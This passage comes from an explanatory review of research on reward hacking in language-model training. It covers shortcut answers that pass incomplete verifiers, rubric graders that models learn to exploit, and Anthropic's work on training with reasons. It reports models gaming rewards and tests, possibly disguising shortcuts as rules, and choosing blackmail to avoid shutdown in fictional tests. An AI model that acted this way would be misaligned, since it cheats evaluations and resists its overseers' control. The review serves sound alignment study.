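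The models received no reward during the HumanEval test, so a faulty score could have affected them only during training. They carried over a learned habit, which is different from misreading a request or from an error in the current measurement. This is close to goal misgeneralisation, except that the training reward had favoured cheating all along.

### A test that checks too little

A model can exploit an incomplete test without editing it. The puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describe several trains, give each one's direction, and ask for a rule that captures the pattern, such as "A train goes east if it has a red car". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so a program often checks only whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name.

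Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping attributes such as colour, and checking the same answer again. The red-car rule still works, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a *shortcut*. The table shows some of the results on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

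| Model | Correct rules at the hardest level | Shortcuts at all levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat version | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, because none of the eight models without this training produced any. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the three OLMo models, which had this training, produced none. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts, but its share of correct rules at the hardest level also rose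 from 8% to 44%.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the incomplete check and the other with the renamed puzzles. In the first run, the reward from the incomplete check began to diverge from the stricter score after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition had only one run, but the runs differed only in the verifier, and using the renamed puzzles removed the reward for lists.

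The models that took shortcuts seem to have interpreted "rule" correctly. GPT-5 nano gave genuine rules for 99% of the easiest puzzles and gave lists mainly on harder ones. A list meets part of the request because it separates the eastbound trains from the others, so a model that couldn't find a pattern may have given the part it could. In training, though, the incomplete check gave this partial answer full credit, which is again a fault in the measurement.

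Some answers were phrased as rules but listed particular cars, in effect "A train goes east if it has car 0, or car 1, or car 2". Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may teach models to conceal shortcuts. But the prompt asked for a rule, so a model with no tendency to conceal shortcuts might also phrase its list as one.

### Rubrics and graders

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of plain-language criteria, and have a second language model grade each answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the grader's verdicts into a reward with

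r = Σ w_j·c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose somebody asks about chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind:

- The answer tells the person to call an ambulance (essential).
- It asks about their medicines (important).
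- It uses plain language (optional).
- It avoids recommending a dose (pitfall).

An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that mentions the ambulance and fails on everything else scores 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. The rubric correctly marks the ambulance as essential, but the smaller items together outweigh it. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle and got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10.

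Other researchers have changed how the verdicts combine. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else, and the reward also includes a separate check of the final answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about the answer's overall quality, much as an examiner might allow for some questions being harder than others. Its method averaged 1.7 points higher than the standard training method across four datasets.

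To see what a rubric adds to a single overall grade, Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. Some versions also benefited from a *reference answer*, a good answer that the grader could compare with or that another model could use to write the rubric. These are their scores on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that physicians wrote rubrics for:

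| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall grade guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12, so some of the information in a rubric is also in a reference answer. The researchers describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than grading against a reference answer, but in the table the difference is only 0.3 points. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones.

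On the main medical test, the relative gain over an unguided grade was up to 31%. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, where style affects the score much less, the gain was up to 7%.

A rubric can fail because it misstates the goal or because the grader misapplies it. If the rubric leaves out something the user needs, its writer has misread the goal, even if the model being trained understood it. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic rubric for every question, it missed requirements specific to each question, and the resulting model did worse. If the rubric is complete but the grader accepts a vague mention of "urgent care" as advice to call an ambulance, the measurement is wrong. The model can learn to exploit either error, because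 training strengthens whatever gets the higher grade.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. Some criteria are also easier to satisfy than others. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Its average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell. The format improvements may have been real, so this result doesn't prove hacking, but the average doesn't show which criteria improved.

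Scores for separate criteria can show which criteria an answer met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a verdict that one answer is better than another doesn't provide this information. Developers can also use a program instead of the grader for anything a program can measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader scores most criteria 0, 0.5 or 1, but for some it only extracts a value from the answer and a tool calculates the score.

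### Training with reasons

A developer can put principles into the text that a model learns from instead of turning them into scores. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted to correct a failure seen in fictional tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, the model learns that it is due to be shut down and can blackmail an engineer to prevent it.

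Models that chose blackmail often described the goal accurately and noted the ethical problem before going ahead, so they hadn't misread the request. As far as the researchers could tell, a score wasn't at fault either. They attribute most of the problem to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

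Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, each showing an assistant declining the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new responses to the same kind of scenario, this time having the assistant also discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on those lowered the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Since the assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, the improvement most likely came from the reasons it gave in the second.

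The most efficient examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, looked much less like the tests. With about one twenty-eighth of the text, they achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the quality of the advice evidently mattered as well as the presence of ethical reasoning.

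Written principles also helped in forms other than conversation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters who behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on cases like the test may also hide the underlying problem, because it reduced misbehaviour on those cases but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from the training cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of this training. The two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

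None of this makes a faulty reward safe. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. *Countdown-Code* is such an environment, and the remedies that worked there changed the training examples or the reward.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it misunderstood a request or understood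 it and did something else.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods carried over fairly well. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are compatible with Lindsey's statement, because each agent worked on a failure that public benchmarks could already measure. Making a fix work on another test of the same failure is easier than getting good behaviour in kinds of situations that nobody has thought to test.
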